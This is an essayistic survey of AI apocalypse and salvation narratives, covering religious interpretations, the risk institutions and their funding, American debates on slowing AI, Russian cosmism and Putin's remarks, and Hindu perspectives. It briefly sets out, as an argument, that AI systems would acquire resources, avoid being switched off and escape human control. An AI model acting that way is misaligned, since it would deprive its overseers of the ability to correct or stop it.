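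### Is it a religious story?

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, calls the hopeful version "Apocalyptic AI" and considers it a new religious movement. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, he compares it with the apocalypses that Jews and Christians wrote under Greek and Roman rule between the second century BCE and the first century CE.

Those writers divided the universe into good and evil. Believers suffered because evil was winning for the time being, a condition Geraci calls alienation, and death was the clearest sign of it. God would then replace the old heaven and earth with new ones and transform humanity. Geraci points out that most of these believers objected only to the sinful bodies people currently had, and expected better ones.

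Moravec and Kurzweil fit this pattern well, with flesh and ignorance in the place of evil and machines in the place of heaven. Kurzweil complains about our frail "version 1.0" bodies, promises power over death, and ends history with an epoch called "The Universe Wakes Up". His account has no devil or day of judgement, though, and he describes the Singularity as neither utopian nor dystopian.

The warnings fit Geraci's account less well, because he considers apocalyptic believers optimists at heart, sure that redemption will come. Yudkowsky used to have that kind of certainty. He writes that he once believed the Singularity was "invulnerable" as long as humanity survived to reach it. He began warning of doom when he stopped believing that a good ending was guaranteed, so his change looks more like a loss of faith than a conversion.

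Other scholars also trace these stories to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century Italian abbot who divided history into an age of the Father, an age of the Son and a coming age of the Spirit, when people would receive direct spiritual knowledge. David Noble, a historian of technology, argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Joachim's hopes shaped the Western belief in salvation through invention. Syed Mustafa Ali criticises Geraci for leaving Joachim out, and adds that Joachim treated the Muslim ruler Saladin as an antichrist. Ali believes that talk of existential risk continues this hostility and helps preserve white dominance.

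On this reading, Kurzweil's epochs of physics and biology correspond to Joachim's age of the Father, the epochs of brains and technology to the age of the Son, and the merger with machines and the waking universe to the age of the Spirit. The match is loose, since six stages will fit into three if the reader chooses where to divide them. Someone who had never heard of Joachim would also put physics before biology and biology before brains.

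To show that one story descends from another, a historian needs evidence of a link as well as a resemblance, such as a book that somebody read or a teacher who passed the idea on. The American writers mostly mention other influences. Vinge cites Good, Moravec, the mathematician John von Neumann and a lot of science fiction. Good was an atheist from a Jewish family, and he told an interviewer that he wrote his paper after looking into artificial neural networks. Russian cosmists also hoped to abolish death through science long before Good wrote, so a history that covers only Western Europe would be incomplete.

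None of this rules out religious influence. People can absorb a story from their culture without citing it, and Good joked in 1998 that Man would probably build "the deus ex machina in his own image". The argument that their ideas descend from religious ones is plausible for Kurzweil and Moravec, but rather weak for Good and Bostrom.

Even if AI apocalypse stories were proven to descend from religious ones, that would not make their predictions false. Johannes Kepler looked for order in the planets partly for religious reasons, and he correctly found that they move in ellipses. Thelot, however, lists six stages that religious apocalypses and AI stories share, from a fallen world through tribulation to utopia, and concludes that the AI warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

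One of Thelot's own examples undermines this. Thelot illustrates the stage where something saves humanity at the last moment with scientists who divert an asteroid. A warning about an approaching asteroid would have nearly all the elements of an apocalypse, and the sensible response would be to check the asteroid's orbit.

Thelot's mention of a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world suggests a better argument. Every date that has passed was wrong, as was Good's deadline of 2000. These failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year, but they are weaker evidence against the danger itself, since most people on the list relied on scripture or revelation and offered no testable mechanism. Using past survival as evidence is also a problem because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of extinction.

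### The case without the religion

People who take the risk seriously usually reply that their argument needs no heaven, no immortality and no particular date. It needs four premises:

- Engineers can build machines that plan and act better than people do.
- They cannot yet reliably give such a machine the goals they intend, or check which goals it has.
- Most goals give a machine reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.
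- People may not notice the problem, or may not be able to correct it, before the machine is too powerful to stop.

Someone who finds mind uploading ridiculous can still accept all four premises. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky wanted each side to state its assumptions about *k* formally, so that historical evidence could count against them. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to build its own successors, researchers may soon be able to measure something like *k* directly.

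In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, doubts that computation can reproduce human intelligence and complains that Bostrom never really explains how a superintelligence would come into being. This criticism is fair, though it looks weaker every year as AI takes over more intellectual work. Grba also sees no reason why software with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom doesn't say that it would. He argues that the machine would seek power as a means to its goal, just as a person who only wants to make paperclips still needs money for wire.

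Grba's criticism of the term "existential risk" is stronger. In a 2002 essay, Bostrom counted the permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, a peaceful and fair society that decided to stop inventing things would belong in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. The transhumanist hope is part of this definition, and someone who doesn't share that hope has no reason to accept the definition. The fear of extinction doesn't depend on that hope, because almost everyone objects to being killed, whatever they believe about humanity's potential.

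### How the stories gained institutions

In Jasanoff's terms, these visions still had to be embedded. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now MIRI, in 2000. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, which gave the subject a base at Oxford until the institute closed in 2024.

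Funding came mostly from people who had become rich through technology. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on extreme risks. Open Philanthropy, funded largely by a Facebook co-founder and his wife, became a major source of grants for research on AI risk. In 2017 it awarded $30 million to OpenAI, which was trying to build advanced AI.

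Some people who feared powerful AI helped to build it, and a comment under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay illustrates their reasoning. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, wrote that making AI safe would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving safety first was unlikely to finish first and would have little influence on the future. Yudkowsky had already answered this argument in the essay, where he wrote that he suspected researchers found the thought of losing the race much more real than the thought of killing everyone.

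Legg co-founded DeepMind two years later. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and at the end of that year he helped found OpenAI, whose stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, with safety as its declared purpose. All three companies adopted the story of danger and concluded that they should be the ones to act.

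In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. The statement did not specify when or how extinction might happen, or who should do what to prevent it. This is probably why so many people could sign it. It also made the warning easy to adopt in other countries, where people could supply those details themselves.

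The executives were soon writing optimistically again. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's is about 1,000 words long and confident throughout, while Amodei's is about ten times as long and full of qualifications. Barkett finds the same four moves in both: the writers deny being prophets before prophesying, present powerful AI as the next stage of history, concede some risks while remaining optimistic, and imply that companies like their own are indispensable.

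Barkett concludes that the vision comes at least partly from these companies' position, since two rivals would otherwise have good reasons to sound different. That may be right, but two essays aren't enough to show it. The obvious test would be to look for the same four moves in essays by people who don't run AI companies. Amodei's later call for a slowdown also makes him a less convincing example of presenting AI's arrival as inevitable, although he still gives companies like Anthropic a central role.

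### A divided country

By 2026 some of the people building AI were asking for help to slow it down. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted an international effort but, unlike MIRI, not an immediate pause. Vinge would have recognised their problem, which is that a company that stops alone will fall behind if its rivals continue, and every company expects them to.

Amodei, who heads an AI company, made the same case in a September essay, and Beijing's cool reply showed how hard the international part would be to achieve. In November he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he still opposed a general pause. Leading companies would have to assess risks, admit outside testers and place evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model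 to help build the next one.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford audits that a small competitor could not, and a company near the front may gain if everyone slows down. But the waiting period and the power to block training would mainly restrict the few companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

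Like the religious objection, the charge is about where the warning comes from, and a warning can be true even if a company profits from it. It is also unclear from the phrase alone whether Sacks rejects the danger or only Amodei's remedy, so it should not count as resistance to the whole story.

Accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, have a more direct answer. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called a form of murder. He accepts that AI will be enormously powerful, but in his account the victims are patients who die while regulators hesitate. The argument is strong if the worst that AI can do is limited and repairable. If extinction is possible, a delay of some years would still mean many deaths, but a mistake would kill everyone and prevent future generations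 from being born. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how likely such a catastrophe is and how much a delay would reduce that likelihood.

Other critics think both sides focus on the wrong problems. Thelot points to facial recognition that misidentifies Black and brown people, predictive policing, and hiring software that excludes disabled applicants. Thelot also asks who would get into the promised paradise, given that its best-known prophets are mostly rich Western men. Grba objects that scholars of existential risk would rather contemplate AI than calamities for which there is plenty of data.

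These harms are real, but they don't show that the larger danger is imaginary. The conflict is mainly over attention, money and political power. A regulator with a small staff may have to choose between auditing hiring software and testing whether a new model can escape control. Some work, such as giving outsiders access to the companies' systems, helps with both. Unfortunately, the two camps often treat each other as the main opponent.

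The federal government has adopted the vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI. The same day, he and AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the executive order left the legal definition of AI unchanged.

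"Superintelligence," Bostrom's word for a machine far beyond human minds, now presumably covers the software that sorts an agency's mail. An American official who uses the term after September 2026 may not be saying anything about machines surpassing people. A researcher who counts the word in government documents will find a sudden increase but learn very little from it about what officials believe.

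## Russia: an older programme of technological immortality

Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, devised a detailed plan to abolish death through technology about a century before Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*. He wanted science to bring back the dead as well as save the living. Writers now treat him as the founder of *cosmism*, a loose group of Russian ideas about mastering nature, overcoming death and moving into space.

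### Fedorov's common task

Fedorov was an Orthodox Christian who, as Siddiqi (2016) explains in *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of Russian Cosmism*, saw Christianity mainly as a religion of resurrection. He concluded that people should follow Christ's example and use science to raise the dead themselves. He called this the "common task" of humanity.

Fedorov's plan rested on a physical idea of death. When a body decays, its particles scatter but do not disappear, so people could in principle collect them, on Earth and in space, and put them back together. He didn't think the mind would need separate treatment. The anthropologist Anya Bernstein, in *Freeze, die, come to life*, quotes his instruction to "reassemble the machine and consciousness will return to it". Each generation would resurrect its parents, and the work would continue back to the first humans. The Earth could not hold everyone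 who had ever lived, so people would also have to settle other worlds.

A serious difficulty is that the same atom may have belonged to many people over the centuries. Early Christian theologians debated a version of this problem when they asked how God would resurrect people eaten by cannibals.

| | Fedorov | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What does he expect? | People control nature and raise everyone who has died | People merge with machines that surpass human intelligence |
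| When? | No fixed date | About 2045 |
| Whom does it threaten or save? | It saves everyone, including the dead | It frees people from ageing and bodily limits |
| Who should act? | All of humanity, as a duty to their ancestors and to God | Inventors, though he expects the trend to continue anyway |

Fedorov's plan doesn't need a machine more intelligent than a person. It doesn't include a machine uprising either, because the enemy is nature.

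*Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (Chepurin and Dubilet, 2023) describes resurrection in Fedorov's thought as a collective duty that the living owe to the dead. The wish to bring back a parent isn't uniquely Russian, since Kurzweil has kept his late father's papers in the hope that an AI could one day recreate him. But Kurzweil doesn't say that everyone must do the same, as Fedorov did. Siddiqi points out that this requirement can seem totalitarian, because every person, living or dead, would have to take part.

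### How cosmism became a tradition

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a provincial schoolteacher, published the basic mathematics of space travel by rocket in 1903. He also wrote a great deal of philosophy. He thought people would have to leave the Earth because of overpopulation and the eventual death of the Sun, and that in space they would evolve into an immortal form of radiation. Unlike Fedorov, who wanted to save everyone, he wanted to stop "defective" people from having children, and in 1918 he called for the extinction of what he considered the "lowest races".

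Siddiqi found very little evidence that Fedorov was Tsiolkovsky's teacher, and therefore the inspiration for the Soviet space programme, as popular histories often claim. In Tsiolkovsky's published autobiography, he met Fedorov at a Moscow library as a teenager, but in the handwritten original he only "noticed" Fedorov, and they probably never spoke. Tsiolkovsky credited Jules Verne with first making him think about rockets for space travel.

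Siddiqi also found no sign that the Soviet space enthusiasts of the 1920s took their ideas from Fedorov. Fedorov's disciples had printed only 480 copies of the first volume of his work, and none were for sale. The term "Russian cosmism" dates from about 1970. The scholar Svetlana Semenova and her colleagues then used it to group Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky and others into a single tradition.

The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Nikolay Fyodorov* still repeats the older story, listing Tsiolkovsky among the people Fedorov influenced. Resemblance could mislead people even about two men who had been in the same library, so it is poor evidence of a link between Russian and Californian ideas.

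### Soviet blood, robots and computers

After the revolution of 1917, some Soviet thinkers pursued similar hopes without God. A small group called the Biocosmists announced a programme to resurrect Lenin. Alexander Bogdanov, a Marxist doctor and novelist who was not a follower of Fedorov, wanted people to exchange blood regularly. In his novel *Red Star* (1908), Martians do this to live longer and to become a kind of universal family.

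Bogdanov won state funding for an institute of blood transfusion in Moscow. He called his goal "physiological collectivism", because he thought an equal society should share bodily strength as well as property. In 1928 he died after exchanging blood with a student who had tuberculosis, but the student survived.

Soviet writers also imagined intelligent machines. Anton Pervushin's chapter in *Imagining AI* divides their robots into evil ones and funny ones. In the film *Loss of Sensation* (1935), an engineer builds robots to spare workers exhausting work, but the authorities use them against strikers. Anatoly Dneprov's story *Crabs on the Island* (1958) is closer to an intelligence explosion. An inventor hopes natural selection will produce a better weapon, so he releases metal crabs that build copies of themselves and compete for metal. The crabs become bigger and fiercer, though not much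 cleverer, and one kills him for the metal in his teeth. Both plots begin with a person who uses machines for a bad purpose or fails to foresee that others will.

The friendly robots mostly appeared in children's stories. Elektronik, the hero of Yevgeny Veltistov's books and a popular television film, is a robot boy who takes a schoolboy's place in class and wants to become human. Werther, in the 1985 series *Guest from the Future*, is a sensitive robot who helps children fight space pirates.

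Soviet publishers needed official approval, so these characters are weak evidence that readers trusted machines. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the authorities banned Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*, a novel about a frighteningly well-organised future state, until the late 1980s.

In the early 1950s, Soviet publications denounced *cybernetics*, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a reactionary American pseudoscience. By 1961, the Communist Party was promising in its programme to use it in industry and planning. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov even argued that nothing in principle prevented a machine from thinking. But the most ambitious Soviet project, Viktor Glushkov's national computer network, was meant to help officials run the planned economy, and the leadership never fully funded it.

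### Immortality after the Soviet Union

The old ideas about defeating death returned to public life in the 1990s. Bernstein interviewed Russian transhumanists in Moscow, mainly in 2013, and later published a book about them, *The Future of Immortality* (2019). In the article she describes two rival camps.

The first believes in cryonics, freezing people soon after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. The company KrioRus, founded in 2006, had frozen 41 people by May 2015. It charged $10,000 for a brain and $30,000 for a whole body. Its director, Valerija Pride, had frozen her mother, and answered "My Mom!" when a woman at a debate with Orthodox critics shouted that Pride wanted to revive a monster.

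Cryonics began in the United States, but Bernstein argues that the Russian version is distinctively concerned with kinship. KrioRus started as a way for activists to preserve their relatives cheaply, and she connects this with Fedorov's idea of a duty to one's parents. The connection is partly documented, since Russian transhumanism took shape around the Fedorov Readings, a conference that his followers organised. However, many of these activists are also libertarians, and their views on research sound closer to California's than to Fedorov's. They dislike ethics committees and want to do experiments at sea, beyond the reach of governments.

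When Semenova died in 2014, KrioRus offered to freeze her for free, but her daughter declined because Semenova had wanted immortality for everyone, not just a chosen few. The family did give the company a hair follicle so that it could preserve her DNA.

Dmitry Itskov, a former media businessman, leads the second camp. In 2011 he launched the movement now called the 2045 Initiative, which planned four artificial bodies:

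- by 2020, a robot that a person controls by thought;
- by 2025, an artificial body that holds a transplanted human brain;
- by 2035, an artificial brain that receives a person's consciousness;
- by 2045, a body like a hologram, with no physical substance.

Nobody met the 2025 deadline. Like Kurzweil, Itskov chose 2045 as his target and hoped to move the mind into a machine, but his plan doesn't require a superintelligence. He compared the final body in the plan to Tsiolkovsky's "radiant mankind". He also drew on Buddhism and yoga, and hoped that moving consciousness into a machine would convince people that they were more than their bodies. Mikhail Batin, another campaigner for longer life, dismissed him as a "crypto-Buddhist" who wanted to escape from life into a computer.

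Itskov had direct contact with the American movement. In June 2013 he spent $3 million of his own money on a congress in New York, where Kurzweil was among the speakers. Two weeks later he was surprised that Bernstein had come from America, which he considered the centre of transhumanism, to study it in Russia. The congress shows that the two movements met, but not which ideas either took from the other. There is much less evidence of Russian ideas shaping American ones. The Mormon Transhumanist Association now calls Fedorov a foundational figure, but it is a later group and may have claimed him in retrospect.

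The Orthodox Church rejected both camps. Vsevolod Chaplin, a Church spokesman, warned in 2013 that human "bio-robots" would fight the people God had created, and blamed the West for the idea. Father Vitaliy Utkin, who debated Pride, also condemned cosmism, because he thought immortality should not come from human effort.

### Is the singularity a Western Christian idea?

Geraci and Noble both trace the hope of technological salvation to religion. Fedorov held this hope in Orthodox Russia long before Kurzweil, which weakens the claim that it is specifically Western.

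Fedorov is much weaker evidence against the claim that the singularity narrative is Christian. Critics have to infer a religious influence on Good and Vinge, but Fedorov said openly that he was continuing the work of Christ. He is probably the clearest example of someone turning Christian resurrection into a technical project.

But people with other beliefs had similar hopes. Bogdanov was a Marxist, Itskov drew on Asian religions, and most of the cryonicists Bernstein describes deny that the soul exists. They may all have absorbed Christian ideas from Russian culture, but that would be hard to disprove, and it would make the claim less informative.

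The Russian case also cannot show what people would have imagined without Western influence. Tsiolkovsky read Verne and borrowed from German thinkers such as Ernst Haeckel, and Orthodox and Western Christians share a belief in bodily resurrection. These shared sources may have produced similar hopes in Russia and the West.

The phrase "Russian singularity" suggests too broad a comparison. Fedorov anticipated the transhumanist promise of life without death, but he did not predict an intelligence explosion or extinction by AI. Nobody has shown that Good or Vinge read him.

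### The state's account: sovereignty and control

Itskov wanted the Russian government to adopt artificial bodies as a unifying "national idea". It didn't, so his programme remained the vision of a small vanguard. Vladimir Putin has shown some interest in the subject. In September 2025 he was overheard on a live microphone in Beijing telling Xi Jinping that repeated organ transplants might even make people immortal. But he discusses AI mainly in terms of national power.

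In 2017 Putin said that the leader in AI would rule the world, as Meyer (2017) reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. By 2024 Russian officials were putting his call for "sovereign" AI into school lessons, according to Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new patriotic lesson for high schoolers* (2024). Putin's vision has institutional support that Itskov's lacked.

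On 26 November 2026, Putin revised his 2017 prediction, saying that even the latest AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority, according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*. He still wanted Russian models, because foreigners could switch off imported software or secretly use it for their own purposes. He added that a model trained on foreign values would pass them on to millions of users. The danger he described was that Russia would lose control of its AI to other countries.

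At other times Putin has come closer to the American warnings. On 1 October he listed three possible causes of universal destruction: war, environmental decline and the loss of control over technological processes already under way (Vedomosti's *Путин заявил о росте рисков всеобщего уничтожения из-за развития технологий* (2026)). He did not mention AI in that sentence, but he said in the same speech that AI already sometimes makes decisions based on its own idea of what is expedient (Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Путин предупредил об опасности цифрового тоталитаризма* (2026)).

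Putin's example was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly treated a warning of five American missiles as a false alarm. Putin suggested that an AI in Petrov's place might have acted differently, according to RTVI's *«Нельзя превращаться в музей былого величия»*. An AI would not need to be superintelligent to mistake a false alarm for an attack. In November he also called for rules on what AI agents may not do without human supervision, according to Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026). These statements are best classed as adaptation, because Putin accepts that machines may escape control but gives the main role to sovereign states.

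Other officials disagree with parts of this. In September 2026, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, called human extinction by AI a hazy prospect, though he took large accidents seriously. He accused AI's creators of fearing lawsuits after a plane crash or a nuclear accident more than they feared for humanity (Argumenty i Fakty's *Медведев назвал туманной перспективу гибели человечества от ИИ*).

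The presidential envoy Kirill Dmitriev answered the American call for a slowdown by saying that nobody can put the genie back in the bottle, as Karymova (2026) reported in *Глава РФПИ высказался о возможности замедлить развитие ИИ*. He rejected the slowdown but did not deny the danger. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, had said in February that AI would never replace people or become conscious, according to Lenta.ru's *В Кремле оценили возможность искусственного интеллекта заменить человека* (2026). But AI may not need to be conscious to cause a catastrophe.

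Russia has also objected to the United States renaming AI "super intelligence", a term that still means ordinary AI in American law. In Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), deputy foreign minister Alexander Alimov called the term a departure from the principle of human control and part of an American attempt to dominate the technology.

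## India: Hindu ideas of time and a state that speaks of opportunity

The arrival of the American story is easier to trace in India than in Russia, which had its own programme of technological immortality long before Kurzweil's reached it, because Geraci, who named "Apocalyptic AI", interviewed scientists and engineers in India. According to Lokmat Times' *Rethinking India's global approach to AI* (2022), his book *Futures of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes how transhumanist ideas gained a foothold in India and how Indian scientists and futurists revised them. The Indian government's account of AI overlaps very little with that of these scientists and futurists.

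### Interviews in Bangalore

In 2012–13 Geraci spent five months at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, where he interviewed nearly 100 people from universities, companies and the hacker scene. In an essay for the International Society for Science and Religion, he recalled that dozens of them warned him that religion and science had nothing to do with each other in India. They then told him about divine images in laboratories and a yearly festival, celebrated by many scientific institutions, whose name is usually translated as "worship of the machines".

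Most of the scientists rejected the idea that people could upload their minds into machines and live forever, though younger Indians were looking into it. Some enthusiasts claim that tradition supports their view. In *Transhumanism in India*, Ahamad, Madan and Singh find a natural compatibility between transhumanism and tradition, citing the ancient pursuit of long life and the many bodies that Hindu gods take on.

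Geraci first used these interviews in an earlier book, *Temples of Modernity* (2018). He returned to Bangalore in 2018–19, according to his faculty page. His fieldwork therefore predates ChatGPT, and it focused on highly educated people in the centre of India's software industry. He warns against extending the results to all Indians or all Hindus, and he thinks he found "local versions of global trends" rather than anything unique. He also admitted to AI & Faith, a network he belongs to, that a scholar of religion may see religion everywhere.

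### Kalki and the end of an age

Hindu tradition divides time into four ages, or *yugas*, each shorter and morally worse than the one before, with lengths traditionally in the ratio 4:3:2:1. The present age, the Kali Yuga, is the last and lasts 432,000 years. The cycle then returns to the first age, the Satya Yuga. Kalki, the tenth and final incarnation (*avatar*) of the god Vishnu, brings about this change and is usually described as riding a white horse (EncycloReader's *Kalki*).

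Geraci's article *A tale of two futures* contrasts this cycle with the linear history of Christianity, which ends permanently in a new world. He argues that technology has become central to both views of the future. Americans wait for a singularity, while Indians can expect science and technology to help end the Kali Yuga.

Some people have identified AI with Kalki, the avatar of Vishnu prophesied to end the present age. Suril Patel, a computer scientist who reviewed Geraci's book for AI & Faith with Kuppa, a fellow American Hindu, recalls a question-and-answer session in which Geraci discussed the idea that "Kalki is AI" in connection with ascetics in northern India. A café owner in the south had the same idea.

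A similar belief exists in Nepal. Geraci and Stephen Kaplan's chapter *Hinduism and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws on the anthropologist Holly Walters, who found that some Hindus there expect Kalki to be an artificial being, according to AI & Faith's *The Ethics of Everything*. They reason that people perform rituals badly in the Kali Yuga and that robots might perform them perfectly.

In 2017 an Indian company introduced a robotic arm that offers an oil lamp to the god Ganesha. Some Hindus saw such machines as the start of a bright future, and others saw them as a sign of the coming apocalypse. Using robots in ritual makes more sense in a religion that values correct practice above correct belief, as Walters (2023) explains in *Robots are performing Hindu rituals. Some worshippers fear they'll be replaced*.

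The Kalki version adapts the singularity story. A being greater than humans still ends the present world, but Vishnu brings this about, and the better world is temporary, because the Satya Yuga will eventually decline as the last one did. The dates are harder to reconcile, because the Kali Yuga traditionally began in 3102 BCE and has about 427,000 years left, while Kurzweil expects the Singularity in about 2045. Anyone who expects Kalki soon has to use a different calendar. One alternative, proposed by the teacher Sri Yukteswar in 1894, is a 24,000-year cycle in which the Kali Yuga was already over.

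The examples of a few ascetics, a café owner and some Nepali worshippers don't show what Hindus in general believe, or that the idea of cyclical time produced a separate Indian story about AI. Geraci's lecture summary, *Saffron Singularity*, describes influence in the opposite direction, with imported stories about AI prompting Indians to think about their gods and myths in new ways.

### What the reviewers objected to

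Padma Kuppa, an engineer who was then a Michigan state legislator, complained that she could find hardly any practising Hindus among the people Geraci thanked in his foreword. This is weak evidence that he consulted few Hindus, because researchers often leave interviewees unnamed, and a hundred scientists in Bangalore presumably included many Hindus. But her complaint is also about who gets to interpret the religion, and an engineer who attends a festival at work is not necessarily the best person to explain what Kalki means.

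Kuppa also found the book's talk of resurrection, perfection and immortality "difficult, awkward and oppressive", because it reminded her of Christian missionaries and colonisers. This objection is stronger, because Geraci developed his categories from Jewish and Christian apocalypses. A researcher who applies them to India may notice Kalki, who resembles a Christian saviour, and miss ideas that have no Christian counterpart.

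*Moksha*, release from the cycle of death and rebirth, fits those categories worst. Some of the academics Geraci consulted thought it conflicts with mind uploading. A transhumanist would count a thousand years inside a machine as a success, but for someone seeking moksha, that time might delay release.

Patel disagreed with them, pointing out that ancient Hindu stories describe a search for a nectar of immortality, that Hindu sages practised surgery when others might have considered it violence, and that Hinduism has few binding doctrines. The first two examples show only that Hindus have wanted longer, healthier lives, which is compatible with wanting release even more. The third point is more convincing. A believer could also decide that an upload is only a copy and that the real self has moved on to its next life. Uploading would then not interfere with moksha, but it would not make anyone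 immortal either.

Patel doubts that uploading will happen. He expects more trouble over religious discipline, since many Hindus still insist on going to temple in person, even though temples streamed services during the pandemic. He imagines Hindus building AI for everyone else but keeping it out of their own worship.

The scientists who rejected uploading may not have been thinking about moksha. Many American scientists also reject uploading because nobody knows how to do it.

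### Enthiran's demon

*Frankenstein's Avatars* (Lakkad, 2018) analyses the Tamil film *Enthiran* (2010), released in Hindi as *Robot*, in which the artificial being is a demon instead of a saviour. A scientist called Vaseekaran builds a robot, Chitti, so that human soldiers won't have to die in wars. He gives it emotions, and it falls in love with the woman he plans to marry. At a military test it recites poetry and asks the officers to choose love over war, so Vaseekaran dismantles it and abandons it.

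A rival, Bora, rebuilds Chitti with a red chip full of destructive code and calls it an *asura*, a kind of demon in Hindu mythology. Chitti kidnaps the bride, much as the demon king Ravana does in the epic *Ramayana*. It has robots build more robots at an exponential rate, and kills Bora when he interrupts. The robots multiply without becoming much cleverer, like the metal crabs in Dneprov's Soviet story, so their growth only resembles an intelligence explosion. Vaseekaran removes the chip, and a court orders Chitti to be dismantled.

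Lakkad thinks the red chip stands for human destructiveness, especially the tendency to wage war. Chitti also says, while taking itself apart, that people carry red chips in their hearts. A reviewer for the newspaper The Hindu thought the message was probably that people may never beat a machine that can think and want things.

The plot supports both readings. Bora's chip causes the killing, but Chitti already loves the bride before Bora rebuilds the robot, as a result of a well-meant upgrade. Vaseekaran unintentionally gave his machine a desire, which is close to Bostrom's problem. The reviewer also compared the army of Chittis to the clones in the *Matrix* sequels, so the film probably draws on Hollywood as well as the *Ramayana*.

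### Two Hindu forecasts

Hindus who write about AI draw opposite conclusions from Hinduism. Katir (2026), in *Why Hindus Should be AI Optimists*, accepts that AI is improving exponentially, that it could take over the work 95% of people do, and that its misuse could wipe out humanity. But he considers a catastrophe "profoundly unlikely" because the gods guide events on Earth. He expects most people to spend their free time on AI-generated entertainment, while a smaller group takes up the long meditation that only renunciates once had time for.

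Katir's optimism has to fit with the Kali Yuga, an age that, in Hindu tradition, gets worse as it goes on. He also argues that humanity survived gunpowder, the Industrial Revolution and the nuclear bomb, but surviving those doesn't show that it will survive AI.

Chinmay Pandya is much more worried in *A Hindu Perspective on AI Risks and Opportunities* (2024). He helps lead the All World Gayatri Pariwar, a Hindu movement that claims 100 million members, and works at a university in northern India. He welcomes AI in medicine and farming but fears that algorithms written by AI will come to control everything and leave people without a purpose. He argues that spiritual growth depends on free will, so a machine that takes over human decisions threatens both *dharma*, or righteous duty, and moksha.

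Pandya adapts the story about losing control and does not predict extinction, but this loss of control could still count as an existential risk. Bostrom once defined humanity's potential partly by technological maturity, but a Hindu could define it by the chance of release. By that definition, a comfortable world in which machines made every choice might be a permanent catastrophe.

The Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks, published Pandya's essay in a series on traditional religions and may have preferred a contributor who shared its concerns. Katir writes from California. Neither writer is a reliable guide to Indian opinion, but together they show that Hindu belief does not determine whether someone fears AI.

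### Modi on fear and fortune

Prime Minister Narendra Modi presented the government's view at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. According to the English text on his office's website, PMINDIA, he said that some people see fear in AI and speak only of that fear, while others see fortune. "India does not see fear in AI," he said. "India sees fortune in AI."

Modi did not say what the fearful people were afraid of, and he never mentioned extinction or superintelligence. He did name some dangers, including deepfakes, content that is unsafe for children, monopolies and the reduction of human beings to "raw material". His best-known line should therefore not be read as a rejection of the extinction story, though it probably discourages Indian officials from telling that story in public.

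He came closer to the question of control when he said that people should give AI "the open sky" but keep the command in their own hands. His example was GPS, which suggests a route and leaves the decision to the driver. But unlike the machines Bostrom warns about, a navigation system has no goal of its own and so no reason to resist when the driver ignores it.

Modi called nuclear power the best example of an earlier choice of this kind, because people had seen both its destructive force and its benefits. The *Statement on AI Risk* had compared AI to nuclear war. Modi's comparison also included the benefits of nuclear power, so it is closer to the South Korean idea of "atoms for development".

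Nuclear comparisons also have a particular history in India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India considers the treaty discriminatory because it recognises five nuclear powers and requires all other members to give up such weapons. Modi didn't mention the treaty, but an Indian official who hears Americans propose nuclear-style controls on AI has good reason to ask which countries those controls would restrict.

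The comparison fits badly with another part of the speech, in which Modi criticised countries and companies that treat AI as a strategic asset and develop it in secret. He argued that if they shared their code, millions of young people could make it safer. That is a good argument for ordinary software, because more people reading the code find more bugs. Nobody would apply it to the design of a nuclear weapon, and it is doubtful for an AI model that could help someone build one, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

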